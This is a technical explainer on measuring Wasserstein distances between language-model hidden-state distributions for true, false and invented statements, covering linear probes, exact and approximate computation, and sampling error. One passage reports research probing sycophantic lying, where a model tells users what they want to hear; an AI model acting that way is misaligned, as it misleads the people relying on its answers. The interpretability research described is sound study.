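# Wasserstein distance between hidden-state distributions as a measure of shifts in how language models represent true and false statements

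## What does it mean to compare distributions of hidden states?

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are by the least average distance that the points of one must move to turn it into the other. Some researchers now use it to compare hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a large language model computes as it processes text. A thousand true sentences about cities yield a thousand vectors, which form a cloud. False sentences form a second cloud, and sentences about invented cities a third. The Wasserstein distance gives a single number for how far apart any two of these clouds are, without training a classifier.

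A Wasserstein distance between two distributions of hidden states means different things depending on where the distributions came from. They can differ because they represent different statements, or because the same statements were reworded, placed after another paragraph, or processed by a retrained model. Writers on the subject use "shift" and "perturbation" for both cases, which makes results easy to misread.

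### From a sentence to a vector

The sentence "The city of Surat is located in India" comes from a collection of true, false and invented statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compiled for *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* to test whether models represent truth. A model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes models of three sizes with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

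Suppose the sentence becomes ten tokens, with the full stop as the last. The model assigns each token a starting vector, and every layer then updates all ten vectors, adding information to each from the tokens to its left. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Ten tokens and 32 layers give 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers, for one short sentence. The model uses them to calculate probabilities for the next token, which can be done without determining where Surat is.

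Researchers usually keep one hidden state out of the 320, so they must choose a token and a layer. They commonly choose the last token because information flows only from left to right, so only the final position can draw on the whole statement, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) note in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. An experiment by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in *The Geometry of Truth* also supports this choice. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by a request to label it. They then replaced single hidden states with those from a run on the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. If a replacement pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE", the hidden state at that spot had influenced the answer. This happened with three groups of hidden states: those over the city's name, those over the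 end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the very end of the prompt, where the answer appears. The model seemed to store information about the statement as a whole in the second group. The full stop also worked better than the last word, because vectors taken from the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself. For example, sentences ending in "China" sat together whether true or false.

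Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to the convention because, in their view, nobody has shown that a signal which arises at "India" is still intact at the full stop. Their probe examines every token instead. The objection applies to distances as well as classifiers, because hidden states taken from the wrong token could fail to show a difference that the model does represent.

Researchers often use the layer where true statements are easiest to distinguish from all others. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is layer 18 of 32 for city sentences in Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model. This preprint supplies most of the direct evidence on Wasserstein distances between true and false statements. Once the layer is chosen, the Surat sentence is a single row of 4,096 numbers.

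### From one vector to a cloud

The collection has 1,392 true city sentences without a "not". Processing all of them the same way gives a table with 1,392 rows and 4,096 columns. Each row is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and the points form a cloud with a centre, a spread and a shape. If every point has the same weight, 1/1,392, the cloud is a probability distribution, and its Wasserstein distance to another such distribution is well defined.

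A statement class is a set of statements that share a label, such as True or False, and the hidden states for those statements form a cloud of points. The 1,358 false sentences of the form "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic" make up one class, and the true sentences of the same form make up another. All these sentences follow one template, so most of the spread inside each cloud must come from the names of the cities and countries. Two clouds could also differ for reasons other than the truth of their statements.

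Points in a cloud can also represent individual tokens. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) uses a Wasserstein distance to compare clouds of neighbouring tokens within a single generated answer. These distances describe stretches of reasoning and don't measure differences between true and false sentences.

People cannot see 4,096 dimensions directly, so plots of hidden states project them onto two. The two-dimensional plots by Poulis and colleagues kept only about a third of the variation on average. A distance calculated from the full vectors avoids that loss, but it also counts variation unrelated to truth.

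### Linear probes and their boundaries

The usual tool for this kind of question is older and simpler. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes hidden states as its input and predicts a label such as True. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed it as a way to study what the layers inside a neural network contribute. In the form that Poulis and colleagues use, the probe subtracts the average training vector μ from a hidden state h, multiplies the result coordinate by coordinate with a list of weights w, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

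p(True) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability is exactly one half wherever the sum is zero. Those points form a flat surface called the decision boundary. Statements on one side count as True and those on the other as Not True. The weights w form a vector perpendicular to the boundary, and the literature calls this vector a truth direction.

Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the boundary. It has to be measured on statements the probe did not see in training. When there are fewer training points than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups of them, even if the labels are random. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 city sentences in 4,096 dimensions and tested on the remaining 478.

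The boundary also divides the whole space, so a probe with only two labels must classify every statement as true or false. This is a problem for invented statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which is neither true nor false because neither place exists. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that such a probe labelled statements of this kind true or false with high confidence, so they added a third label. A distance between clouds avoids this problem because it can be measured separately from invented statements to true ones and to false ones.

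### The early separability result

Marks and Tegmark ran Llama 2 models on simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. When they plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy in the two larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they also took the average hidden state for true statements about cities, subtracted the average for false ones, and added the difference to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements.

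To test how much of this reflects truth rather than wording, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the same statements, without using a language model. These classifiers reached 99% accuracy on the number comparisons, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the model represents truth. On the city sentences, they did no better than chance. A text classifier trained on number comparisons scored 49% on the Spanish vocabulary, where the published probes scored 97%, so wording cannot account for the transfer. These results suggest that the separation is real, at least on simple facts.

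*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible account of how a linear separation of true from false statements arises. It describes a one-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. Tracking which kind of text it was processing helped the model predict later tokens, and the linear separation emerged during training.

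A direction that separates true from false statements in one set of sentences may not separate them in another. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city sentences at layers 4 to 10 of a Llama model and tested them on sentences containing "not", the probes ranked almost every false sentence above the true ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that probes carried over well between most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

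### Two designs behind the word "shift"

Suppose hidden states are points on a number line, with two true statements at 1 and 2, two invented ones at 3 and 4, and two false ones at 6 and 7. A probe that must separate the true statements from the other four puts its boundary at 2.5.

If the invented statements are instead labeled True, retraining the probe moves its boundary to 5. The points don't move, so the distance between the true and the false statements is still 5, and the other distances between the three classes are also unchanged.

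The input can also change while the labels stay as they were originally. If, for example, placing an instruction in front of every sentence adds 10 to every position, the true statements move to 11 and 12, and the false ones to 16 and 17. The distance between the classes is still 5, and a newly trained probe would separate them as well as before. But each class has moved by 10, so the old boundary at 2.5 now puts all six statements on the same side.

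Dies and colleagues used this kind of relabelling, called a label perturbation, in their probing experiments. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, retrained it with some invented statements, or some fictional ones (about entities from known works of fiction), counted as True, and checked how its classification of real true statements changed. A retraction is a true statement that the probe classified as True before the change and Not True after it. In the early versions of the preprint (November 2025 to January 2026), they also calculated Wasserstein distances, for sixteen models, between the distributions of vectors for five statement types: true, false, invented, fictional and a control made of random vectors. This is the main published use of the distance on true and false statements, and it compares different classes at one moment. Such a distance might help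 to explain why one relabelling turns the probe's boundary further than another, but it cannot measure the effect of relabelling, because the model's weights and hidden states stay the same. The current version (2026) uses Euclidean distances instead.

An input perturbation changes the wording or context of the statements, which changes the hidden states. The current version of the same preprint also includes such an experiment, in which Dies and colleagues placed 100 invented statements in front of each question and asked the models directly whether a city statement was true. The median model stopped accepting just over half of the true statements it had previously accepted. When the researchers only relabelled the same kind of statements for a probe, the median retraction rate for cities stayed below 2%. The first figure describes the models' answers and the second a probe's classifications,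 so the gap between them is not a clean measurement, and it would be misleading to treat both as "the effect of the perturbation". The experiment with added text did not measure distances between the hidden states with and without that text.

Several studies do examine hidden states before and after a change, using other measures:

- Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts the two truth directions were nearly at right angles in many layers.
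- Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, took the difference between a model's vectors for a true and a false response to the same statement, then measured how the angle and length of that difference changed when relevant text came first. The angle was near 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones.
- Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put one statement inside another, in the form "Given x, P", and used a probe to estimate how far support for P survived each x.

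The model can change as well. Ying and colleagues report that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, pushes sycophantic lying further from other types of truth.

In before-and-after data, unlike in a comparison between classes, each vector has a known partner. The Surat sentence has one position without the instruction and another with it, so we can measure directly how far it moved. The Wasserstein distance ignores these pairs and is calculated from whichever matching of the two sets of vectors gives the smallest average distance. It therefore can't exceed the average distance the statements moved, and it may be much smaller. If a new context only swapped the positions of two statements, the Wasserstein distance would be zero even though both had moved.

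### Three questions for a measure

A researcher with two clouds of hidden states might want to know whether the classes can be told apart, how far apart they are, or whether one of them has moved. Probe accuracy measures how well a flat boundary separates the classes. Once they no longer overlap, accuracy hardly depends on the size of the gap. On the number line, moving the false statements from 6 and 7 to 600 and 601 would not change a perfect score. The Wasserstein distance directly measures how far apart the clouds are, in the same units as the hidden states.

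To tell whether a class has moved, we have to compare it with its own earlier position. The same calculation can do this, with the true statements before the change as one cloud and the same statements after it as the other. But it needs hidden states from both conditions, and a label perturbation produces only one set.

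## How is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of hidden states calculated?

To calculate a Wasserstein distance, we look for the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Suppose the first set consists of the hidden states x₁, …, xₙ of n true statements, and the second of the hidden states y₁, …, yₘ of m false ones. Each xᵢ starts with a weight of 1/n, and each yⱼ must receive a weight of 1/m. A plan for the move is a table of numbers Pᵢⱼ, each giving the weight moved from xᵢ to yⱼ. No entry can be negative, every row must add up to 1/n, and every column must add up to 1/m. A table that meets these conditions is called a coupling.

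W₁ is the smallest average distance that any coupling allows:

W₁ = min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖

Here ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two vectors. W₂ uses squared distances and takes the square root at the end:

W₂ = √( min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a textbook, proves that both are distances in the strict mathematical sense. They are the same in both directions, they equal zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

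Couplings allow a point's weight to be split between several destinations. The city sentences require this because 1,392 true statements cannot be paired one to one with 1,358 false ones. For example, if one cloud has points at 0 and 3, and another has one point at 0 and two at 3, the first has a weight of 1/2 at 0 but the second has only 1/3 there. The remaining 1/6 has to move 3 units, so W₁ is 0.5. If two clouds have the same number of points, no splitting is necessary, because some one-to-one pairing always has the smallest average distance of any coupling.

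W₁ is never larger than W₂, and W₂ can be much larger when a few points move far. If 99 of 100 points stay where they are and one moves by 100, W₁ is 1 and W₂ is 10. Readers therefore need to know which one a study reports as "the Wasserstein distance."

### In one dimension, sorting is enough

Take the numbers {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 7}. In one dimension, the cheapest plan pairs the smallest number with the smallest, the second with the second, and so on. The 1 goes to 2, the 2 goes to 3, and the 4 goes to 7, so the moves are 1, 1 and 3. This gives

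W₁ = (1 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 5/3 ≈ 1.67

W₂ = √((1² + 1² + 3²) / 3) = √(11/3) ≈ 1.91

For W₁, another pairing is equally good. It leaves the 2 where it is and sends the 1 to 3 and the 4 to 7, for a total of 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 again. But the squares of these moves add up to 13 instead of 11, so the sorted pairing is the only best one for W₂.

W₁ is also the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the share of points at or below each position. In the example, these functions differ by 1/3 between 1 and 3 and between 4 and 7, and agree everywhere else, so the area is 5 × 1/3, or 5/3. This method also works for lists of different lengths. *Fast Estimation of Wasserstein Distances via Regression on Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2025) gives the running time in one dimension as proportional to n log n, roughly the time needed for sorting, so a laptop can handle millions of numbers.

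There is a third way to arrive at W₁, and it works in any number of dimensions. Lu and Tsao (2026), in *Optimal transport meets speech*, a tutorial, give it as the "dual" form:

W₁ = max over f of (average of f over one cloud − average of f over the other)

Here f can be any function that changes by at most 1 when its input moves by a distance of 1. In the example, f(x) = x gives the full distance, because the averages are 4 and 7/3, which differ by 5/3. If we scale a linear probe's weight vector w to length 1, its score w · h is also one of these functions, so the gap between the average scores of true and false statements can never exceed W₁.

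### Exact calculation with thousands of coordinates

Vectors with 4,096 coordinates have no natural order, so sorting doesn't work and a computer has to search for the coupling with the smallest average distance. It first calculates the distance between the hidden states of every true and every false statement. For the city sentences, this gives a table of about 1.9 million distances. A linear programming algorithm then finds the coupling using only this table, so the number of coordinates doesn't affect this step.

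According to Lu and Tsao, standard exact solvers take about n³ steps, where n is the number of points, so twice as many points take about eight times as long. This is around 3 billion steps for 1,400 statements, which is manageable, but 10¹⁵ for 100,000 tokens.

Two recent studies calculated exact distances between clouds of hidden states, and both reduced the number of coordinates first:

- Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, compared several answers that a model gave to the same prompt. They treated each answer as a cloud of token vectors from the middle layer, and projected the vectors at random onto 128 dimensions to save time.
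- Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, compared clouds from consecutive layers of two small models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Quemy used 4,000 tokens from each layer and kept 16 directions, which came from a principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the points vary most. The reason was statistical, since the error from a finite sample shrinks very slowly when there are many dimensions.

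Dropping directions can hide differences between the two sets of hidden states, although a projection like Quemy's can't create differences because it never lengthens distances. In Pythia-160m, the 16 retained directions accounted for between 16% and 83% of the squared token-specific movement, depending on the layer. The measured distance reflects only the directions the researcher kept, which may not include the one that separates true from false statements.

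### Averaging over coordinates

The per-coordinate distance takes less compute because it treats each coordinate as a separate one-dimensional problem. We list the first coordinate of every true statement and of every false one, sort both lists, and calculate the distance between them. We then repeat this for the other 4,095 coordinates and average the results. This method needs no solver, but it discards all information about how the coordinates vary together.

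For example, two Gaussian clouds in two dimensions can look clearly different on a plot and still have a per-coordinate distance of exactly 0. Suppose both are centred on zero with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, but the coordinates have a correlation of +0.8 in the first cloud and −0.8 in the second. The points then lie along the rising diagonal in the first cloud and the falling diagonal in the second. The per-coordinate distance is 0 because each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both clouds.

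To find W₂, we can turn the axes by 45 degrees so that they run along the diagonals. On the first new axis, the first cloud has a variance of 1.8 and the second a variance of 0.2. On the other axis, it is the other way round. For one-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean, W₂ is the difference between their standard deviations, which here is √1.8 − √0.2 ≈ 0.89 on each axis. The new coordinates are independent within each cloud, and for such distributions the squared distances simply add up, as *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes. So

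W₂ = √(0.8 + 0.8) = √1.6 ≈ 1.26

A second problem is that the per-coordinate distance depends on the choice of axes. In the example, rotating the axes changed it from 0 to 0.89, although the clouds stayed the same. Rotation does not change W₁ or W₂, because it preserves every distance between points.

In 4,096 dimensions, the effect of the axes can be much larger. Suppose the false cloud is a copy of the true one, shifted by a distance of 64. W₁ is 64 whatever the direction of the shift. If the shift is spread evenly over all coordinates, each one moves by 1, and the per-coordinate distance is 1. If the shift is all in one coordinate, the other 4,095 add nothing to the average, so the per-coordinate distance is 64/4,096, or about 0.016.

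The even shift is the largest result that the per-coordinate method can give for that W₁. In general, with d coordinates,

per-coordinate distance ≤ W₁ / √d

To see why, take the best coupling for the full vectors. For any pair of points it joins, the average difference per coordinate is at most the straight-line distance divided by √d. The coupling also gives a valid pairing for each coordinate alone, and pairing the values in sorted order can't increase their average difference. The per-coordinate distance is therefore at most W₁/√d. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, √d is 64, so a per-coordinate distance of 0.01 means that W₁ is at least 0.64, but it gives no upper limit. Small values may only reflect the division by √d, and a value of zero doesn't show that the two sets of hidden states are the same.

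An even simpler variant pools the coordinates of all statements in each class into one long list and sorts the two lists. For the true city sentences, the list would have about 5.7 million numbers. Software for the one-dimensional distance takes a list, so a researcher who flattens a table of hidden states gets this variant, perhaps unintentionally. Pooling discards the information about which coordinate each number came from. If every true statement were at (0, 1) and every false one at (1, 0), both lists would contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the pooled distance would be 0, while the per-coordinate distance would be 1 and W₁ would be √2. When all three calculations use W₁, the pooled distance can never be larger than the per-coordinate one.

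### Random directions

The sliced Wasserstein distance also reduces the problem to sorting, but it does not depend on the model's coordinate axes. We pick a random direction, project every point onto it, and calculate the one-dimensional distance between the two sets. We repeat this for many directions and take the average. *Accelerating Frequency Domain Diffusion Models with Error-Feedback Event-Driven Caching* (2026), which evaluates generative models, uses 10,000 directions and reports both the sliced distance and a distance for each coordinate.

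In d dimensions, projecting a shift of length 1 onto a random direction typically shrinks it to length 1/√d, which is 1/64 for our 4,096 coordinates. To correct for this, *Denoising Data with Measurement Error Using a Reproducing Kernel-Based Diffusion Model* (2025) multiplies the sliced W₁ by √d. For W₂, the correction is to average the squared one-dimensional distances and multiply by d. Quemy shows that the result never exceeds the true W₂², and that the two are equal if one cloud is a shifted or evenly enlarged copy of the other.

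In other cases the sliced distance is too low. For the two correlated clouds, the rescaled sliced W₂ is about 0.87, while the true W₂ is 1.26. The method still detects the difference between the clouds because most directions don't line up with the original axes.

The sliced Wasserstein distance works less well when two classes differ in only one direction out of thousands. *Relation-Aware Slicing in Cross-Domain Alignment* (2025) points out that random directions in high dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another. They also tend to be nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the classes differ, so each projection captures only a small part of the difference. Rescaling restores the size of the difference but also enlarges the sampling noise.

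One remedy is to search for the direction in which the one-dimensional distance is largest, which gives the max-sliced distance. *Partial Identification under High-Dimensional Potential Outcomes and Confounders via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a more general version that searches for a small set of directions. For true and false statements, this direction might well be close to the truth direction of a linear probe. But the search is a form of training, and it will find some gap even between two random halves of the same class. A fair test needs separate statements for choosing the direction and measuring the distance, as it does with a probe.

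### Approximate couplings and Gaussian clouds

The Sinkhorn algorithm keeps the full vectors and simplifies the search for a coupling. It minimises

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² − λ · H(P), where H(P) = −Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

H(P) is the entropy of the coupling, which is higher when each point spreads its weight over more destinations. λ sets how much the entropy counts. The algorithm starts from a table with entries exp(−‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²/λ), so closer pairs get larger values. It rescales the rows so that each adds up to 1/n, then the columns so that each adds up to 1/m. Rescaling the columns changes the row sums, so the algorithm repeats both steps until all the sums are right. Lu and Tsao credit this method, which Marco Cuturi introduced to machine learning in 2013, with making transport distances practical for large datasets. It also runs well on graphics processors.

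The algorithm blurs the coupling, more so when λ is large. If we compare a cloud with points at 0 and 1 to an exact copy of itself, the true distance is 0. With λ = 1, however, the algorithm sends about 27% of the weight to the wrong point, for an average squared move of 0.27. With λ = 0.1, the error falls below 0.0001. Smaller values of λ are more accurate but need more rounds, and the exponentials can become too small for the computer to represent. A suitable λ also depends on the size of the hidden states, so the same setting can blur one layer much more than another. A variant called the Sinkhorn divergence corrects for the nonzero distance between identical clouds by subtracting half the value the algorithm gives when comparing each cloud with itself.

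The last option is to summarise each cloud by its mean m and its covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of every coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. If both clouds are Gaussian, there is an exact formula:

W₂² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The symbol tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. In one dimension, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is a standard deviation. Peyré (2025) derives both formulas in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*.

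Real clouds of hidden states need not be Gaussian. *Computational Optimal Transport* cites a proof that the formula then gives a lower bound on W₂, because it uses only means and covariances. Suppose half the points in one cloud are at −1 and half at +1, while the other cloud is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The formula gives 0, but W₂ is about 0.64. Statements that follow a template could easily form separate clumps, for instance by country, and the formula would miss such differences in shape. Estimating the covariances also takes a lot of data. With 4,096 coordinates, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which a researcher would have to estimate from some 1,400 statements.

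The table shows how much computation each variant needs for two sets of n points in d dimensions, and the W₂ value it gives for the two correlated Gaussians.

| Variant | Main work | Result for the correlated clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact coupling | about n³ steps | 1.26 |
| Per-coordinate average | d sorts of n numbers | 0 |
| All coordinates pooled | one sort of n × d numbers | 0 |
| Sliced, rescaled | one projection and one sort per direction | 0.87 |
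| Sinkhorn | about n² steps per round | close to 1.26 if λ is small |
| Gaussian formula | about d³ steps | 1.26 |

The exact calculation is usually fast enough for a few thousand statements. The faster variants make more sense when the sets contain hidden states from many thousands of tokens, or when a study has to repeat the calculation for every layer of many models.

### When points trade places

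None of these variants depends on which statement a point belongs to. If points at 0 and 10 swap places, the distance is 0 even though each point has moved by 10. If the point at 0 instead moves to 12 and the point at 10 moves to 3, they move 9.5 on average, but W₁ is only 2.5 because the matching with the smallest total distance pairs 0 with 3 and 10 with 12.

Recall that in a before-and-after comparison, the distance can't exceed the average distance that the statements moved. If statement i has the hidden state aᵢ before the change and bᵢ after it, this means that

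W₁ ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖

W₁ is at most the average distance that the hidden states move, because matching every statement with itself is one of the couplings that the minimum runs over. Ding and colleagues prove similarly that W₂ is at most the square root of the average squared distance. The hidden states must therefore have moved if the Wasserstein distance is large, but they may also have moved if it is small.

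Quemy compared the two sides in practice by dividing W₂² by the average squared distance that tokens move from one layer to the next. In Pythia-160m, the ratio was between 0.82 and 1.00 at the nine layer transitions where the sample was large enough to measure it, so the Wasserstein distance captured most of the movement. A large part of that movement was a common shift, in which every point moves by the same amount in the same direction. The ratio is exactly 1 for a pure common shift. A new prompt might rearrange statements within their cloud much more than a single layer does. Since a before-and-after experiment records both hidden states for each statement, it makes sense to report the average paired move alongside the Wasserstein distance.

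### Other ways to compare two clouds

The simplest alternative is the distance between the means of the two clouds. For W₂, *Computational Optimal Transport* gives an exact relationship:

W₂² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + W₂²(after centring both clouds on zero)

The first term is the common shift and the second is the difference in spread and shape. For the correlated Gaussians, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.6. For two clouds that differ only by a shift, the second term is 0 and W₂ equals the distance between the means. At the last transition in Pythia-160m, Quemy found that the squared common shift was 84 times as large as the remaining movement of individual tokens. If a study reports only W₂, the value might therefore reflect little more than the distance between two means, and readers could check this if the study gave both terms.

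Another option is to average the distances between all pairs of points, one from each cloud. This requires no coupling, and the current version of the preprint by Dies and colleagues uses pairwise Euclidean distances of this general type. But this average depends on the spread within each cloud as well as the gap between them. For example, comparing {1, 2, 4} with itself gives 1.33 rather than 0.

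The energy distance corrects for this by subtracting the spread. In its squared form, it is

2 · average ‖x − y‖ − average ‖x − x′‖ − average ‖y − y′‖

where x and x′ are points from the first cloud, and y and y′ are points from the second. For {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 7} it is 10/9, and for identical clouds it is 0.

Maximum mean discrepancy has the same structure, but it replaces distances with a similarity score called a kernel. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2b²), where the researcher sets the width b. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the first cloud, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. With this kernel, it cannot exceed 2. For two single points, it is 0.79 when they are b apart and 2.00 when they are either 5b or 50b apart, while the Wasserstein distances are b, 5b and 50b.

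Both measures need only about n² comparisons and no solver, and both can detect differences in shape that comparing means would miss. They work well for testing whether two classes of statements have different distributions at all. The Wasserstein distance has an advantage for measuring how far apart the classes are, because its value is the average distance points move when one set is transported onto the other.

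## How large must a distance be before it exceeds sampling error?

The Wasserstein distance between two samples is almost never zero, even when both come from the same distribution. Suppose we split the 1,392 true city statements at random into two groups of 696. The groups contain different statements, so nearly every hidden state differs from the one it is matched with in the other group, and the distance between the groups, called the sampling floor, is positive. A distance between true and false statements is evidence of a difference only if it exceeds the floor for samples of the same sizes.

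Sampling error in W₁ doesn't average out to zero, because W₁ can't be negative. Suppose a distribution has half its weight at 0 and half at 1, and we draw two samples of two points each. Over many repetitions, positive and negative differences between the sample means cancel, but W₁ between the samples averages 0.375. With 100 points in each sample, it still averages about 0.056. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) describes this upward bias in political science, where researchers use the distance to compare the views of voters and politicians and can mistake sampling error for disagreement.

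### Why the floor is high in many dimensions

The distance due to sampling error shrinks as samples grow, at a rate that depends on the number of dimensions. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bounded the average distance between a distribution and a sample of n points from it. If extreme values are rare enough, the average W₁ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) in one dimension and n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d above 2. The same rates hold for the distance between two samples of n points from the same distribution, because that distance is at most the sum of their distances to the distribution.

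For points spread evenly over a cube, the rate can't be better than this. Fournier and Guillin divide the cube into about n small ones, with sides proportional to n^(−1/d). A sample of n points is likely to leave many small cubes empty. The distribution's weight in an empty cube must move to a sample point outside it, typically about one small cube's width away. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many points in one dimension and 65,536 times as many in 16. In 4,096 dimensions, the factor has more than 1,200 digits.

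Sampling error can hide even a large difference. Suppose we draw two samples of 1,400 points each from a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Nearly all pairs of points are between 87 and 94 apart, so even the best coupling has an average distance of about 88, although the true distance between the distributions is 0. If we shift one sample by 10, W₂² rises by about 100, from roughly 7,800 to 7,900, and W₂ rises by only 0.6.

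The sampling error for hidden states is probably smaller than this, because they don't vary equally in all directions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension. If the points lie on a ten-dimensional surface, for example, the error shrinks like n^(−1/10), however many coordinates the vectors have. The paper also shows that if the distribution consists of m tight clusters, the error is of order √(m/n) until the sample is large enough for the spread within clusters to matter, and only then does the slower rate apply. This might be true of statements about cities if their hidden states group by country. But researchers rarely know the intrinsic dimension, so they have to measure the sampling error on their own data.

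One-dimensional variants largely avoid the problem. The floor of the per-coordinate distance shrinks like n^(−1/2) regardless of how many coordinates there are. For a Gaussian coordinate with standard deviation σ, the average W₁ between samples of n and m points is approximately

floor ≈ 1.29 · σ · √(1/n + 1/m)

For two samples of 1,400 points with σ = 1, sampling error alone produces an average per-coordinate distance of about 0.05. Spreading the shift of 10 evenly over all 4,096 coordinates moves each one by 0.16, which is three times that level, whereas the same shift barely changed the full distance. The average loses this advantage if the shift is all in one coordinate, because the shift then adds only 0.002 to it.

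The sliced distance also has a floor that shrinks like n^(−1/2), as Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, note.

### Classes of different sizes

The floor depends on both sample sizes, and the smaller sample matters more. The city collection that Dies and colleagues used, including the sentences with "not", has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and only 700 fictional ones. For coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a floor of 0.035 between true and false statements and 0.055 between true and fictional ones. Even if all three classes had the same distribution, the fictional statements would appear more than 1.5 times as far from the true ones as the false statements would.

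In the first version of their preprint (November 2025), Dies and colleagues reported an average distance of 2.28 between true and fictional city statements, and 0.40 between true and false ones. Unequal class sizes can't explain a gap this large unless the hidden states are very widely spread.

A common way to estimate a floor is to split one class in half and measure the distance between the halves. Splitting the true city statements gives two halves of 1,384 points each and a floor of 0.049. This floor is too high for the comparison with false statements and too low for the comparison with fictional statements. Hung makes the same objection to split halves in general. One solution is to draw 700 statements at random from every class, measure the distances, and average over many draws. This discards data and raises every floor, but it makes the comparisons fairer. The floors can still differ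 if one class is more spread out than another.

### A measured floor for hidden states

Quemy compared consecutive layers of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m and directly measured the distance that sampling error alone produces. The study tested whether a layer gets from its input distribution to its output distribution with the smallest possible average squared movement of tokens, in which case the ratio of W₂² to the actual average squared movement is 1. It didn't involve true and false statements.

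Quemy drew two independent samples of 4,000 tokens and projected them onto 16 dimensions. Because the samples are independent, sampling error inflates W₂² but not the actual movement, which is measured by comparing each token with itself. The raw ratio of W₂² to actual movement can therefore exceed 1, which is impossible for the true ratio. To correct for this, Quemy subtracted the W₂² between two independent samples from the later layer.

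Subtraction works well if the second cloud is a shifted copy of the first, but it may leave an error if the shape changes too. Quemy therefore tested the procedure on two artificial moves that are optimal by construction, a shift of the whole cloud and a uniform expansion, which should both give a ratio of 1. At the four transitions in Pythia-160m that passed the final check, they gave ratios between 1.00 and 1.13 for the movement that remains after removing the common shift. A ratio of 1.07 in the real data is within the method's precision, which Quemy puts at 10–15%, so it need not indicate a mistake.

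The final check was to discard any transition where the floor exceeded 30% of the movement in question. The result depended on whether this movement included the common shift. If dᵢ is the move of token i and d̄ is the average move, the average squared distance splits into two parts:

average ‖dᵢ‖² = ‖d̄‖² + average ‖dᵢ − d̄‖²

The first term is the common shift and the second is the token-specific movement. A common shift is always optimal, so a layer with a large common shift will look efficient even if it moves individual tokens inefficiently. A large common shift also makes the floor look small relative to the total. Between layers 1 and 2 of Pythia-160m, the common shift was 3.4 times as large as the token-specific movement, so the floor was 51% of the token-specific movement but only about 12% of the total.

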